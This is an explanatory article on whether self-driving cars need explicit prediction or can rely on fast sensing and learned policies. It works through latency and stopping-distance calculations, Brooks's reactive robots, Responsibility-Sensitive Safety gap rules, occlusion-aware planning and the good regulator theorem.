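# Self-driving cars: learning from experience, world models, and how much prediction fast sensing replaces

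## What it means for a car to react, to predict and to learn

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. It senses its surroundings with cameras and often radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). For most of the industry's history, developers built this software in separate parts that detected other road users, forecast where they would go, and planned a path that avoided them. More recently, several companies have replaced most or all of these parts with one neural network trained on recorded driving. This change has revived an old question in robotics about how much a machine that moves among people needs to predict.

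### One braking van

A self-driving car follows 20 metres behind a van on a city street, at the same speed. A pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of the van, and the van starts to brake.

A car that reacts works from the *current state*, meaning the positions, headings and velocities of the car and the road users around it, as estimated from its sensors. When the car is following a van, its software measures the gap and the van's speed many times a second and brakes when the gap becomes too short. The software does not predict where the van will be three seconds from now. The time from when the van starts braking to when the car responds is the *latency*, which includes delays in the sensor, the computer and the brakes.

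A car that forecasts adds a step. As it drives, its software makes a *forecast*, an explicit estimate of where the van and everyone else will be over the next few seconds, and then chooses a speed and path to fit. The simplest kind, the *constant-velocity forecast*, assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and heading. Here it goes wrong at once, because the van has barely slowed and the forecast shows it continuing at that speed. Before the van had lost much speed, a forecast that also used the brake lights and the pedestrian would show it stopping. A decision's *horizon* is how far ahead, in seconds, events matter to it. Pulling out to overtake the van has a longer horizon than keeping a safe gap.

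A rule that seems purely reactive can include a forecast. One common rule is to brake when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below some number of seconds. That quotient is the time to a collision only if both vehicles keep their present speeds, so the rule relies on a constant-velocity forecast. People who say that a car merely reacts usually still allow it to use velocities, and so to forecast in this way.

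The remaining option is a *policy*, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into an action or a short planned path. After training on many scenes with braking vans, it brakes in similar scenes, though it has no hand-written rule about gaps and no part of the program outputs a forecast. If pedestrians at the kerb often appeared a second before hard braking in the training scenes, the network may slow the car when one appears there, and an onlooker would say that the car had anticipated the van's braking.

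Developers train policies in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, the policy copies recorded human driving. In *reinforcement learning*, it improves by trial and error against a reward, a score that might rise with progress along the route and fall with each collision. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy drive all the vehicles, including the van. Many reinforcement-learning methods also train a *value function*, which estimates how well things will go from a given state onward without predicting where anyone will be.

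*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Imitation comes first and produces a policy that drives like a competent human in common situations. Reinforcement learning follows and concentrates on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. It is needed because imitation alone has a long-known weakness. A policy that drifts a little from what the human did enters situations that are rare in the recordings, makes larger errors there, and drifts further (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Careful drivers seldom find themselves three metres behind a braking van, so their recordings hold few examples of getting out of that position.

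### From a chain of modules to one network

In the classical design described by Nebot and Berrio Perez, a sequence of programs processes the raw sensor data, including data about the van. A localization layer compares the data with a stored map to determine the car's own position. Perception software finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities, so the van is now recorded as a labelled object with a speed. Prediction software forecasts the objects' paths over several seconds. A planner generates a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a controller converts that path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Engineers can test or replace each part separately, which is much of the design's appeal.

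Forecasting is hard to separate from planning. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), at the London company Wayve, judged most of the chain mature and said behaviour prediction and planning were holding driverless cars back. They objected that the forecast inherits every error perception makes, and that it depends on the plan, because other people respond to what the car does. An oncoming driver may slow down if the car pulls out to pass the van, but she will not if it stays put. The prediction module has to forecast her speed before the planner has decided whether to pull out.

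A more general problem is that each module has its own target. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and that a prediction module can predict futures the planner cannot use effectively. *End-to-end* driving aims to address this by training the whole mapping, from sensor data to a path or control command, for the final driving task.

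A self-driving system described as "end-to-end" may or may not forecast. Some end-to-end systems have no separate steps for perception and forecasting. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of conditional imitation learning, in which a network takes a camera image, the car's own measurements and a high-level command, and outputs an action directly. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, took the same approach on public roads in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network that runs from camera input to vehicle control. UniAD, a research system from 2023, is also end-to-end, but it includes detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting, all organised around planning.

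In another intermediate design, designers train a network to forecast as an extra task, which improves its internal description of the scene, and then remove the forecasting output from the car. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report which of these extra outputs stay in the deployed system.

### Three places for a model of the world

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change, given what the car does. A plain forecast predicts where the van will be in three seconds, whereas a world model predicts where it will be if the car brakes, which may differ from where it will be if the car sounds its horn. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) describes world models as compressing observations into a compact internal state, predicting how that state will evolve under different actions, and then using the imagined results to control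 the machine.

Such a model can run in the car as part of a planner. The software proposes several paths, runs the model forward on each and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Drive-WM, one of the systems covered in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), generates images of several possible futures and scores them to choose a path. WoTE does something similar with a map-like view from above.

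The world model can also stay in the data centre as a simulator. The policy trains on thousands of imagined braking vans inside the model, then drives on the road without it. Imagine-2-Drive trains its policy this way, and Hawke and colleagues had already argued for learning from imagined states, partly because it makes training data go further. A simulator such as CARLA serves the same purpose, but programmers wrote its traffic behaviour by hand.

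The last place is inside the policy itself. A network trained on enough traffic may contain, somewhere in its weights, information about what vans do after pedestrians step out. None of its outputs is labeled "future", so researchers have to look for this kind of model indirectly.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) sorts world models by use: neural simulation, data synthesis, planning in a compressed internal space, and reasoning. Simulation and data synthesis happen mostly during training, and planning happens mostly in the car. For a claim about prediction, where a model runs matters more than its use, because a company can truthfully report that its cars make no forecasts on the road even if it trained them in a simulator that makes many.

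### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, researchers compare the system's output with recorded driving, which its choices can't change. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's choices affect what it encounters next. The standard examples are nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, for open-loop testing and nuPlan, a planning benchmark with a simulator, for closed-loop testing. *Perception in Plan* (2025) gives the same examples.

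Suppose the policy brakes half a second late behind the van. An open-loop test measures a small deviation from the human driver's path, but the next image still comes from the recording, in which the human braked on time and kept a comfortable gap. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the van closer. Only the closed-loop test can show whether the delay is harmless or ends in a collision.

Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop scores may also reward shortcuts based on the car's own motion, since carrying on as before is right most of the time. The review of earlier designs in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports this. In that review, new network architectures often raised open-loop scores but improved closed-loop scores much less than changes to the scene representation or the training objective did.

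The *non-reactive* test, of which NAVSIM is the best-known example, falls between the two. Researchers use real sensor data and score the car's planned path against recorded traffic, but the other road users follow the recording whatever the car does. The test can show that the car would have hit the van, but not that the driver behind would have braked too.

### Brooks and the robots that did without a model

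The best-known argument for reacting comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When he began building mobile robots in 1984, most researchers thought a robot's control system should consist of parts for sensing, planning and execution. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that Brooks's alternative set off a "firestorm of interest".

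*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) criticized two early robots as excruciatingly slow, even though they worked in almost entirely static rooms and used the largest computers available. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, and the Cart, built at Stanford, sensed their surroundings, constructed a model of them and planned a path through the model. Most of the computing time went into perception and model-building. The planner worked from the model and could ignore the actual world.

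Brooks's replacement was the *subsumption architecture*, which *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) builds up in layers of competence. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above that heads for distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors, all of them run at once, and a higher layer can override the signals of a lower one. If the higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the lower one keeps running and the robot still avoids obstacles. The top layer on Brooks's list would reason about the behaviour of objects and change plans accordingly, which is close to what a prediction module does.

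In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is never out of date and leaves out no detail. He added that "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough." Most of his robots ran on a clock tick of 0.04 seconds.

The robots were simple, and they worked. Allen treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. It sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away, avoiding collisions. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose control program fitted on one chip of 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects and stopped short of them, though Brooks had to add active braking because they were fast for the range of their sensors. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It kept no information for longer than three seconds. Once the part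 that found cans had lined the robot up, the arm started to move because the wheels had stopped turning, without any message from that part. Herbert therefore needed no "internal expectations" about what would happen next, and if a person put a can in its hand, it took the can.

Brooks accepted partial models that each served one behaviour, and he rejected the charge that he wanted no representation at all. His example was Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed to build a map of landmarks and find its way by it. He wrote that systems of this kind "can make predictions about what will happen in the world". He objected to having one central model for the whole machine to consult.

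### The argument under test

Carried over from MIT's offices to a city street, Brooks's observation becomes an argument against the prediction module:

1. Sensing is fast. The car observes its surroundings many times a second, and its latency is short compared with the time in which traffic changes.
2. A fresh observation is more accurate than an old forecast. The sensors measure where the van is now; a forecast from two seconds ago can only estimate it.
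3. Errors can be corrected at the next cycle. If the car brakes too gently, the next observation shows the gap shrinking, and the car brakes harder.
4. So forecasting is largely unnecessary.

The conclusion covers explicit forecasts on the road, not simulators used in training, and "largely" allows for the constant-velocity forecast inside a simple braking rule. Premise 1 is an engineering matter and can be measured. Premise 3 also involves physics, since a correction works only if the car still has enough distance to carry it out. Premise 2 compares two estimates of the present, so it supports the conclusion only for decisions that depend on the present, and how much they do depends on how far ahead the manoeuvre extends.

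The other claim is that experience can replace an explicit world model, so a policy trained on enough driving will act well without any component that predicts how the surroundings will change. A small early example is a six-legged robot from Brooks's group that learned to walk in a minute or two, after about 20 trials per leg, from little more than a switch on its belly that signalled failure. For cars, the argument relies on large amounts of driving data. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that networks trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond suitably to construction zones and emergency vehicles, although nobody programmed those responses. Hawke and colleagues cite Brooks in arguing against hand-written planners, but the learned driver they propose includes a predictive model of the world.

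The weaker form of this claim is that the car needs no world model on board. The stronger form is that training needs none either, so the car can learn only from recorded driving and on real roads, not in a simulator. Both forms allow that the policy may have learned an implicit world model, in which case experience would have built a world model rather than replaced one.

The two claims are also independent. Tom and Jerry reacted quickly using a program fixed in a chip, without learning anything. A well-trained policy with a slow camera would fail premise 1, but it might still brake in time for the van because of the pedestrian at the kerb.

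## How much forecasting faster sensing removes

How much road a car needs to correct an error by braking depends on its speed v, its latency τ and the deceleration b that its brakes can deliver. The car covers v·τ before the brakes act and a further v²/(2b) while they bring it to rest:

stopping distance = v·τ + v²/(2b)

Responding takes τ seconds and shedding the speed takes v/b, so the decision to drive at speed v has a horizon of at least

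minimum horizon = τ + v/b

Holding the current speed is safe only if the road within the stopping distance will be clear when the car gets there. The table uses b = 7 m/s² in both formulas, which is hard braking on a dry road. The longer latency, 1.5 seconds, is roughly that of a human driver who isn't expecting trouble.

| Speed | Latency | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total | Minimum horizon |
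|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.5 s | 45 m | 64 m | 109 m | 5.8 s |
| 30 m/s | 0.1 s | 3 m | 64 m | 67 m | 4.4 s |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 1.5 s | 21 m | 14 m | 35 m | 3.5 s |
| 14 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 14 m | 15 m | 2.1 s |

On the motorway, the quicker response saves 42 m, but the car still needs 64 m and 4.3 seconds to brake, which no sensor or computer can shorten. In the city it saves only about 20 m, but that is more than half of the total stopping distance. Reducing latency below 0.1 seconds gains little more, because at that latency the braking distance already exceeds the latency distance at any speed above 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace.

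A latency of 0.1 seconds is also optimistic. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the response of their driving software. In 99% of runs the software responded within 0.319 seconds, or within 0.450 seconds when a remote server did the planning over a wireless link. The simulator supplied the object detections directly, so real sensors would add to both times. The stopping formula also leaves out how delay disturbs steering and control. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports that simulated driving performance collapsed suddenly at a latency of around 150 milliseconds.

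The braking van is an easier case than a stationary obstacle. Suppose the van and the car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s, and the car brakes as hard as the van does, only τ later. Both need 14 m to stop, so the gap shrinks by just v·τ. That is 1.4 m with a latency of 0.1 seconds, but 21 m with a latency of 1.5 seconds, enough for the car to hit the van. In this case, fast sensing removes nearly all the need to forecast the braking.

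The result depends on the van staying in its lane and braking no harder than the car can. On a motorway at 30 m/s, a 20 m gap is more than six times what a car with 0.1 seconds of latency needs if the van brakes. If the van instead swerves away and reveals a stationary lorry just beyond it, the same gap is 47 m too short for the car to stop.

### What the next observation can correct

If a road user accelerates or brakes at a steady rate a, a forecast that assumes constant velocity is off by ½·a·h² after h seconds. For a = 3 m/s², which is firm braking, the error is 1.5 cm after 0.1 seconds, 0.38 m after 0.5 seconds and 13.5 m after 3 seconds. Because the error grows with the square of the time, measuring ten times as often cuts the error between measurements to a hundredth.

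This is the best argument for sensing often, and it holds for any choice the car can revise at the next cycle. But sensing often does not shorten the horizon of the choice itself, which at 30 m/s is 4.4 seconds even with the faster response. Over that time the same error reaches 29 m. A new observation every tenth of a second shows how the van has moved so far, but whether 30 m/s was a sensible speed depends on what happens over the following four seconds.

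### Why the current state needs a past

A single camera image shows where the van is but not how fast it is going. The simplest way to estimate its velocity is to divide the difference between two measured positions by the time Δt between them. If each position has an independent random error of σ, the velocity has an error of √2·σ/Δt, so shortening Δt makes the estimate worse. With σ = 10 cm, two frames a tenth of a second apart give a velocity error of 1.4 m/s. At 30 frames per second, two neighbouring frames give an error of 4.2 m/s, which is too large to tell whether a van at 14 m/s has begun to brake.

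Faster frames help only when the software averages over a window. Fitting a straight line to half a second of positions reduces the velocity error to about 0.24 m/s at 10 frames per second and 0.16 m/s at 30. The real gain is probably smaller, because a detector that misplaces the van in one frame tends to misplace it the same way in the next. Averaging also adds a delay, because the slope of the line is the velocity at the middle of the window, a quarter of a second ago. For a van braking steadily at 3 m/s², that estimate is 0.75 m/s too high.

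Radar avoids much of this, since it measures velocity directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave. But it measures only the part of the velocity that points towards or away from the sensor, so it reveals little about the speed of a cyclist crossing in front of the car.

Detection also adds latency. Perception software usually waits for an object to appear in several frames before treating it as real, so that the car doesn't brake for every brief false detection. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), a study of small drones that dodge moving obstacles, therefore includes the decision time of the tracker and the trigger in the latency. A car whose radar updates every 50 milliseconds may have a latency several times that long.

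### Time-to-contact

In 1976 the psychologist David Lee described a way to time braking without estimating distance or speed. The image of an approaching object grows, and its size divided by its rate of growth equals the time left before contact. An object of width W at distance Z fills an angle of about W/Z. If the distance closes at speed v, the angle grows at W·v/Z² per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and leaves Z/v, the time to contact.

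Lee proposed that drivers regulate their braking by watching how the time-to-contact changes. When a driver brakes at the constant rate that brings the car to rest exactly at the object, the time-to-contact falls by half a second every second. *Visual Control of Braking* reports a test in which people used a brake to control their approach to an object on a screen. Their time-to-contact changed at an average rate of −0.51, very close to the predicted −0.5. Adding a ground surface, which gave them cues to distance and speed, made no overall difference.

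Z/v, here read off an image, is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it contains the same constant-velocity forecast. Padfield, Lee and Bradley, who apply the theory to helicopter and aircraft pilots, define Z/v as the time to closure "at current velocity".

When the van starts to brake, it and the car are moving at the same speed, so the van's image is not growing and the time-to-contact reading is infinite. Half a second into hard braking, the gap is 19.1 m, the closing speed is 3.5 m/s and the reading is 5.5 seconds, but the car would hit the van in 1.9 seconds if it did nothing. After another half second, the reading is 2.4 seconds and the true time is 1.4. The error shrinks with each new observation, which is why the method works for a driver who keeps watching and has room to spare.

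### The left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses the oncoming lane without a green arrow, so oncoming traffic doesn't have to stop. Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to travel 14 m to clear the lane. The turn takes √(2·14/2) ≈ 3.7 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 15 m/s travels 56 m.

Even with a perfect measurement of the oncoming car's current position, a self-driving car must estimate where that car will be over the next 3.7 seconds to decide whether to go. A constant-velocity forecast gives a minimum gap of 56 m, plus a margin. If the oncoming driver accelerates at 2 m/s², she covers another 14 m and the gap has to be 70 m. If she is slowing down to turn off, the self-driving car may wait unnecessarily.

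Fast sensing still helps, because the car can abort the turn for part of the way. Suppose the oncoming lane begins 5 m ahead. With a latency of 0.1 seconds and hard braking, the car can stop short of the lane in response to anything that happens in the first 1.9 seconds, and is then committed for the remaining 1.9. With a latency of 1.5 seconds, it can respond only to what happens in about the first half second, and is then committed for 3.3 seconds. If the oncoming driver accelerates at 2 m/s² from the moment the car is committed, the constant-velocity forecast is off by 3.5 m in the first case and 10.7 m in the second. Lower latency shortens the forecast that the turn depends on, but some forecast remains because the car takes time to cross a lane.

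The car needs to forecast only until it can next reach a safe state whatever other road users do. Keeping a gap to the van ahead is reversible, since going slightly too fast now means braking slightly more later. Creeping forward to see round a corner is also reversible, but entering the oncoming lane or overtaking on a two-lane road commits the car.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) builds this distinction into a planner. Each step of a plan must avoid collisions if other road users behave as expected. It must also leave the car able to brake safely whatever they do, within set limits on their speed and acceleration. If no plan meets both conditions, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre checked in the previous cycle.

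### Hidden road users and unknown intentions

Frequent observation cannot correct an error about something the sensors have never observed. Nyberg and colleagues tested this in a one-dimensional simulation of a car approaching a crest, with perfect detection of everything in view. Near the top, the sensors reach only 15 m ahead. The car's target speed is 15 m/s and it can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 m to stop from that speed even with no latency. With the planner's 0.2-second cycle, the highest speed from which it can stop within 15 m is about 11 m/s.

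One experiment tested three versions of the planner with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest. The first forecast only visible vehicles, kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second had a safety filter that checked for possible hidden vehicles. It drove on as before for two seconds and then braked as in an emergency, even when the road was clear. The third included possible hidden vehicles in its planning, slowed down early and never needed the filter. All three replanned five times a second, so the differences came from how each one accounted for hidden vehicles.

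In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out that a car may be unable to move at all if it has to rule out every pedestrian who might be behind a parked lorry. They limit the probability of a collision instead. Their method simulates many short futures in which the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view and then brakes hard, and it counts the share without a collision. It then restricts the car's acceleration to keep that share above a chosen threshold. Although the simulated car only reacts, its speed depends on a model of who might step out.

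Wang and colleagues also argue that a learned policy struggles here because it cannot learn to connect a hidden object with a safe action. That is too strong as a general claim. The parked lorry is visible, and a policy can learn to slow down beside parked lorries if the recordings contain enough examples of human drivers doing so.

Visible road users can pose a similar problem, because the sensors do not measure their plans. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated motorway slip roads where human-driven cars cut in ahead of automated ones. Reactive automated cars responded only when the human-driven car had crossed the lane line, while predictive ones responded from the start of the manoeuvre. The estimated risk peaked about halfway through the cut-in with the reactive cars and stayed marginal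 throughout with the predictive ones.

A second comparison used the same car-following rule for every vehicle, to check that the result did not come from differences in driving style. In heavy merging traffic, there were on average 411 conflicts among the reactive cars and 6 among the predictive ones. The simulation advanced in 0.1-second steps for both types, so the reactive cars responded late because of their rule for what counted as a cut-in, and a higher frame rate would not have helped.

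The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction. The sensors were idealised, and the predictive cars responded from the start of every manoeuvre, whereas a real predictor misses some cut-ins and predicts others that never happen. A car that reacted to sideways velocity, which is part of the current state, would probably have detected many of these cut-ins before the other car crossed the lane line. Even so, a simple rule that made a modest forecast at the right moment removed most of the conflicts.

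### Worst-case bounds in place of forecasts

Another way to handle unknown intentions is to stop estimating them and to assume the worst that another road user might reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked this out at the driver-assistance company Mobileye under the name *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. Its best-known rule concerns following another car. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The minimum safe gap is

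d = v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The car behind accelerates by at most a during its latency τ and then brakes by at least b, and the car in front brakes by at most B. If the gap falls below d, the car behind has to brake by at least b, once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards.

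The latency appears in the first three terms. For two cars at 30 m/s, with a = 2, b = 7 and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 69 m at a latency of 1.5 seconds, 28 m at 0.5 seconds and 12 m at 0.1 seconds. In tests by Dehler and colleagues, the wireless link added 0.13 seconds of latency, which would add about 5 m to the gap. Their car may use the remote planner only while the gap is large enough for the slower response.

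Even with no latency, the formula would require a gap of 8 m, because it allows for the car in front having better brakes. If the car behind can guarantee braking at only 5 m/s², perhaps on a wet road, that gap grows to 34 m. If there is no limit on how hard the car in front may brake, the last term vanishes and the formula treats every vehicle ahead as standing still. The gap at 0.1 seconds of latency is then 68 m instead of 12 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters.

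Worst-case assumptions make car-following less efficient, even with moderate parameters. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) compares RSS with a rule for cars that communicate with each other. The second rule's following times were on average 17% more efficient at 40 km/h and 38% more efficient at 120 km/h. In effect, information about the car in front replaced part of the worst-case assumption, and a sufficiently reliable forecast could do the same.

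The rule also lets the car drive as it likes until the gap becomes unsafe, and then requires it to brake. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by researchers at the European Commission, compared RSS and two similar models from a United Nations regulation with a model of its own, in which the driver brakes gently as soon as a risk begins to develop. This anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations in which a crash was unavoidable. RSS bounds what may happen, so the car doesn't need to guess, but it gives the car no reason to slow down early, as a forecast can.

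RSS also relies on assumptions about the future. When another driver's route is unknown, the car has to check every possible route. For hidden road users, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject planning for the absolute worst case, because a car at a junction beside a building could never pull out if it had to allow for a hidden vehicle moving at unlimited speed. They let the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed and that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out.

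They treat a stationary vehicle hidden by the car in front in the same way. At 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², a car would need a gap of 45 m, or 1.5 seconds, to stop in time, and ordinary motorway drivers keep much smaller gaps. So the self-driving car may assume that the driver in front has kept a safe distance too. These assumptions are predictions of how people behave, fixed in advance and the same for everybody.

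RSS still makes an explicit forecast in emergencies. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must try to avoid a collision, provided that doing so causes no other accident. To plan the manoeuvre, RSS extrapolates the other car's motion from its present speed and acceleration, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "naive prediction".

### How much latency each road user allows

The stopping formula can also run backwards, from the available distance to the latency that the car can afford. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, at Harvard and the chip maker NVIDIA, use it to decide how many camera images a car needs to process. For each road user they require that

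distance covered while reacting + distance covered while braking ≤ 0.9 × available distance

where the available distance runs from the car's present position to the other road user's position at the later moment under test. By that moment the car must also be travelling at no more than 0.9 times the other's speed. The program starts from a latency of one second and lowers it in steps of 33 milliseconds until both conditions hold. The reaction time includes an allowance for the five frames that the perception software takes to confirm an object. The reciprocal of the tolerable latency is the required frame rate, and each camera has to meet the demand of the most urgent road user in its view.

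Hsiao and colleagues tested the estimate on nine simulated scenarios with NVIDIA's driving software. In five of them, the car avoided a collision even at one frame per second. The hardest scenario needed six frames per second. In that scenario, the car was travelling at 40 mph with traffic on both sides when the vehicle ahead swerved out and revealed a stationary obstacle. The estimates were conservative in every scenario and never required more than 36% of the images that three cameras produce at 30 frames per second.

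For some combinations of speed and distance, no frame rate is high enough to prevent a collision. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and the model's minimum braking of 4.9 m/s², a car needs 33 m to stop after its brakes take hold, so it would hit a stationary obstacle that appeared 30 m ahead even if its camera ran at a thousand frames per second. Hsiao and colleagues found only a narrow band of cases, between those that any camera can handle and those that none can, in which a rate of 15 frames per second or more prevented a collision. The model does not account for hidden road users or objects that the software has not yet detected, so its low frame rates are safe only for traffic already in view.

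Estimating the tolerable latency requires a forecast, because the available distance depends on where the other road user will be. In the offline tests, the program read those positions from the recorded run. When Hsiao and colleagues ran it live inside the driving software, it had to use predicted paths, and its estimates changed. Most of the change came from the predictions, and little came from errors in the current state.

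## Whether a policy learned from experience already contains a model of the world

A car that pulls out to overtake is committed for several seconds, and no sensor can measure what will happen in that time. A policy may still choose well because the outcomes of many similar situations in training shaped how it drives. Whether such a policy works without a model of the world depends on what its network has learned.

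### How a value function learns to avoid a crash

In reinforcement learning, the outcomes often go into a value function V(s), which estimates how much reward will follow from state s. The *Bellman equation*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, ties the value of each state to the value of the next one:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward on the current step and s′ is the state that follows. The *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen next, given how the policy drives.

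Suppose a car on a two-lane road pulls out to pass a van when an oncoming car is 90 m away and the two are closing at 30 m/s. Call this state A. One second later the oncoming car is 60 m away (state B), and after another second 30 m (state C). From C the car crashes four times in five, for a reward of −100, and otherwise squeezes back into its lane, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9 per second, the values are

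V(C) = 0.8 · (−100) = −80
V(B) = 0.9 · (−80) = −72
V(A) = 0.9 · (−72) = −64.8

The learner doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. It starts with every value at zero, and after each step it moves V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′). If it moves halfway each time and the first three attempts all end in crashes, the values develop like this:

| After attempt | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
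| 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | −22.5 | −75 |
| 3 | −10.1 | −45 | −87.5 |

The low value moves back one state with each attempt. After the third attempt, pulling out in state A has a lower value than staying behind the van, which loses only a little time and has a value of, say, −2. Training then makes the policy less likely to pull out there. On the road, it stays behind the van without estimating where the oncoming car will be in three seconds.

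V(s) alone is not enough to choose an action, because comparing actions requires predicting the state each one leads to. Some methods therefore learn a value for every pair of state and action. Others use V(s) only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and the policy then drives without it.

The number −64.8 contains much less information than a forecast. It doesn't show where the oncoming car will be, and a skid towards a wall could have the same value. The value also depends on the drivers the learner met. If oncoming drivers in another country usually slow down for an overtaking car, the value is wrong there. The learner has no separate estimate of their behaviour to update, so it needs new experience to correct the value.

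The discount factor γ sets the horizon. A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ, and the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, or 10 seconds if the policy acts every 0.1 seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weight falls gradually, to 0.37 at 10 seconds and 0.05 at 30 seconds.

Because γ sets the horizon in steps, a policy that makes decisions more often has a shorter horizon in seconds at the same γ. At 30 decisions per second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 3.3 seconds, which is shorter than the 4.4 seconds that a car at 30 m/s needs to respond and stop. A crash 4.4 seconds away has a weight of 0.64 at ten decisions per second but only 0.27 at thirty. To keep the horizon at 10 seconds, developers would have to raise γ to about 0.997.

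### The good regulator theorem

Several writers have tried to prove that good control requires a model, however the controller came by it. The oldest such proof comes from two cyberneticians, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its premises are:

1. The state of the system, S, and the response of the regulator, R, together determine an outcome Z. For a car behind a van, S is what the van does, R is the car's braking and Z is the resulting gap.
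2. Each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability.
3. The regulator chooses its response, possibly at random, according to the state S.
4. The best regulators are those whose outcomes vary least, as measured by the entropy of Z.
5. The simplest of the best regulators never chooses at random between responses that lead to the same outcome.

Conant and Ashby conclude that the response of the simplest best regulator is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

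The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator is not among the best. In a best regulator, then, all the responses used in a given state lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change that outcome.

This is much less than the title suggests. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on a green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest good regulator always holds the putter at 63 degrees. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so the fixed putter would count as a model of the hole. A car that looked up its braking force in a printed table of gaps and speeds would also qualify.

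The theorem's premises also fit driving poorly. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, whereas much of a self-driving car's work is estimating that state. Low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome either, since the outcome would never vary for a car that hit every van. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complex. A trained network with millions of weights is unlikely to be the simplest regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the theorem has little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises rarely hold in the real world.

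Conant and Ashby also draw a distinction that is more useful for cars than their theorem. An error-controlled regulator responds once the outcome has begun to go wrong, while a cause-controlled one responds to whatever is about to disturb it. A cow's brain uses error control when it makes the muscles and liver produce more heat because the blood has cooled, and cause control when nerves in the skin sense ice-cold air and trigger the heating before the blood cools. Error control always leaves some variation in the outcome. A car that brakes when the gap to the van shrinks is error-controlled, while one that slows for the pedestrian at the kerb is cause-controlled. With a short latency, the error-controlled car has only a small disadvantage in this case.

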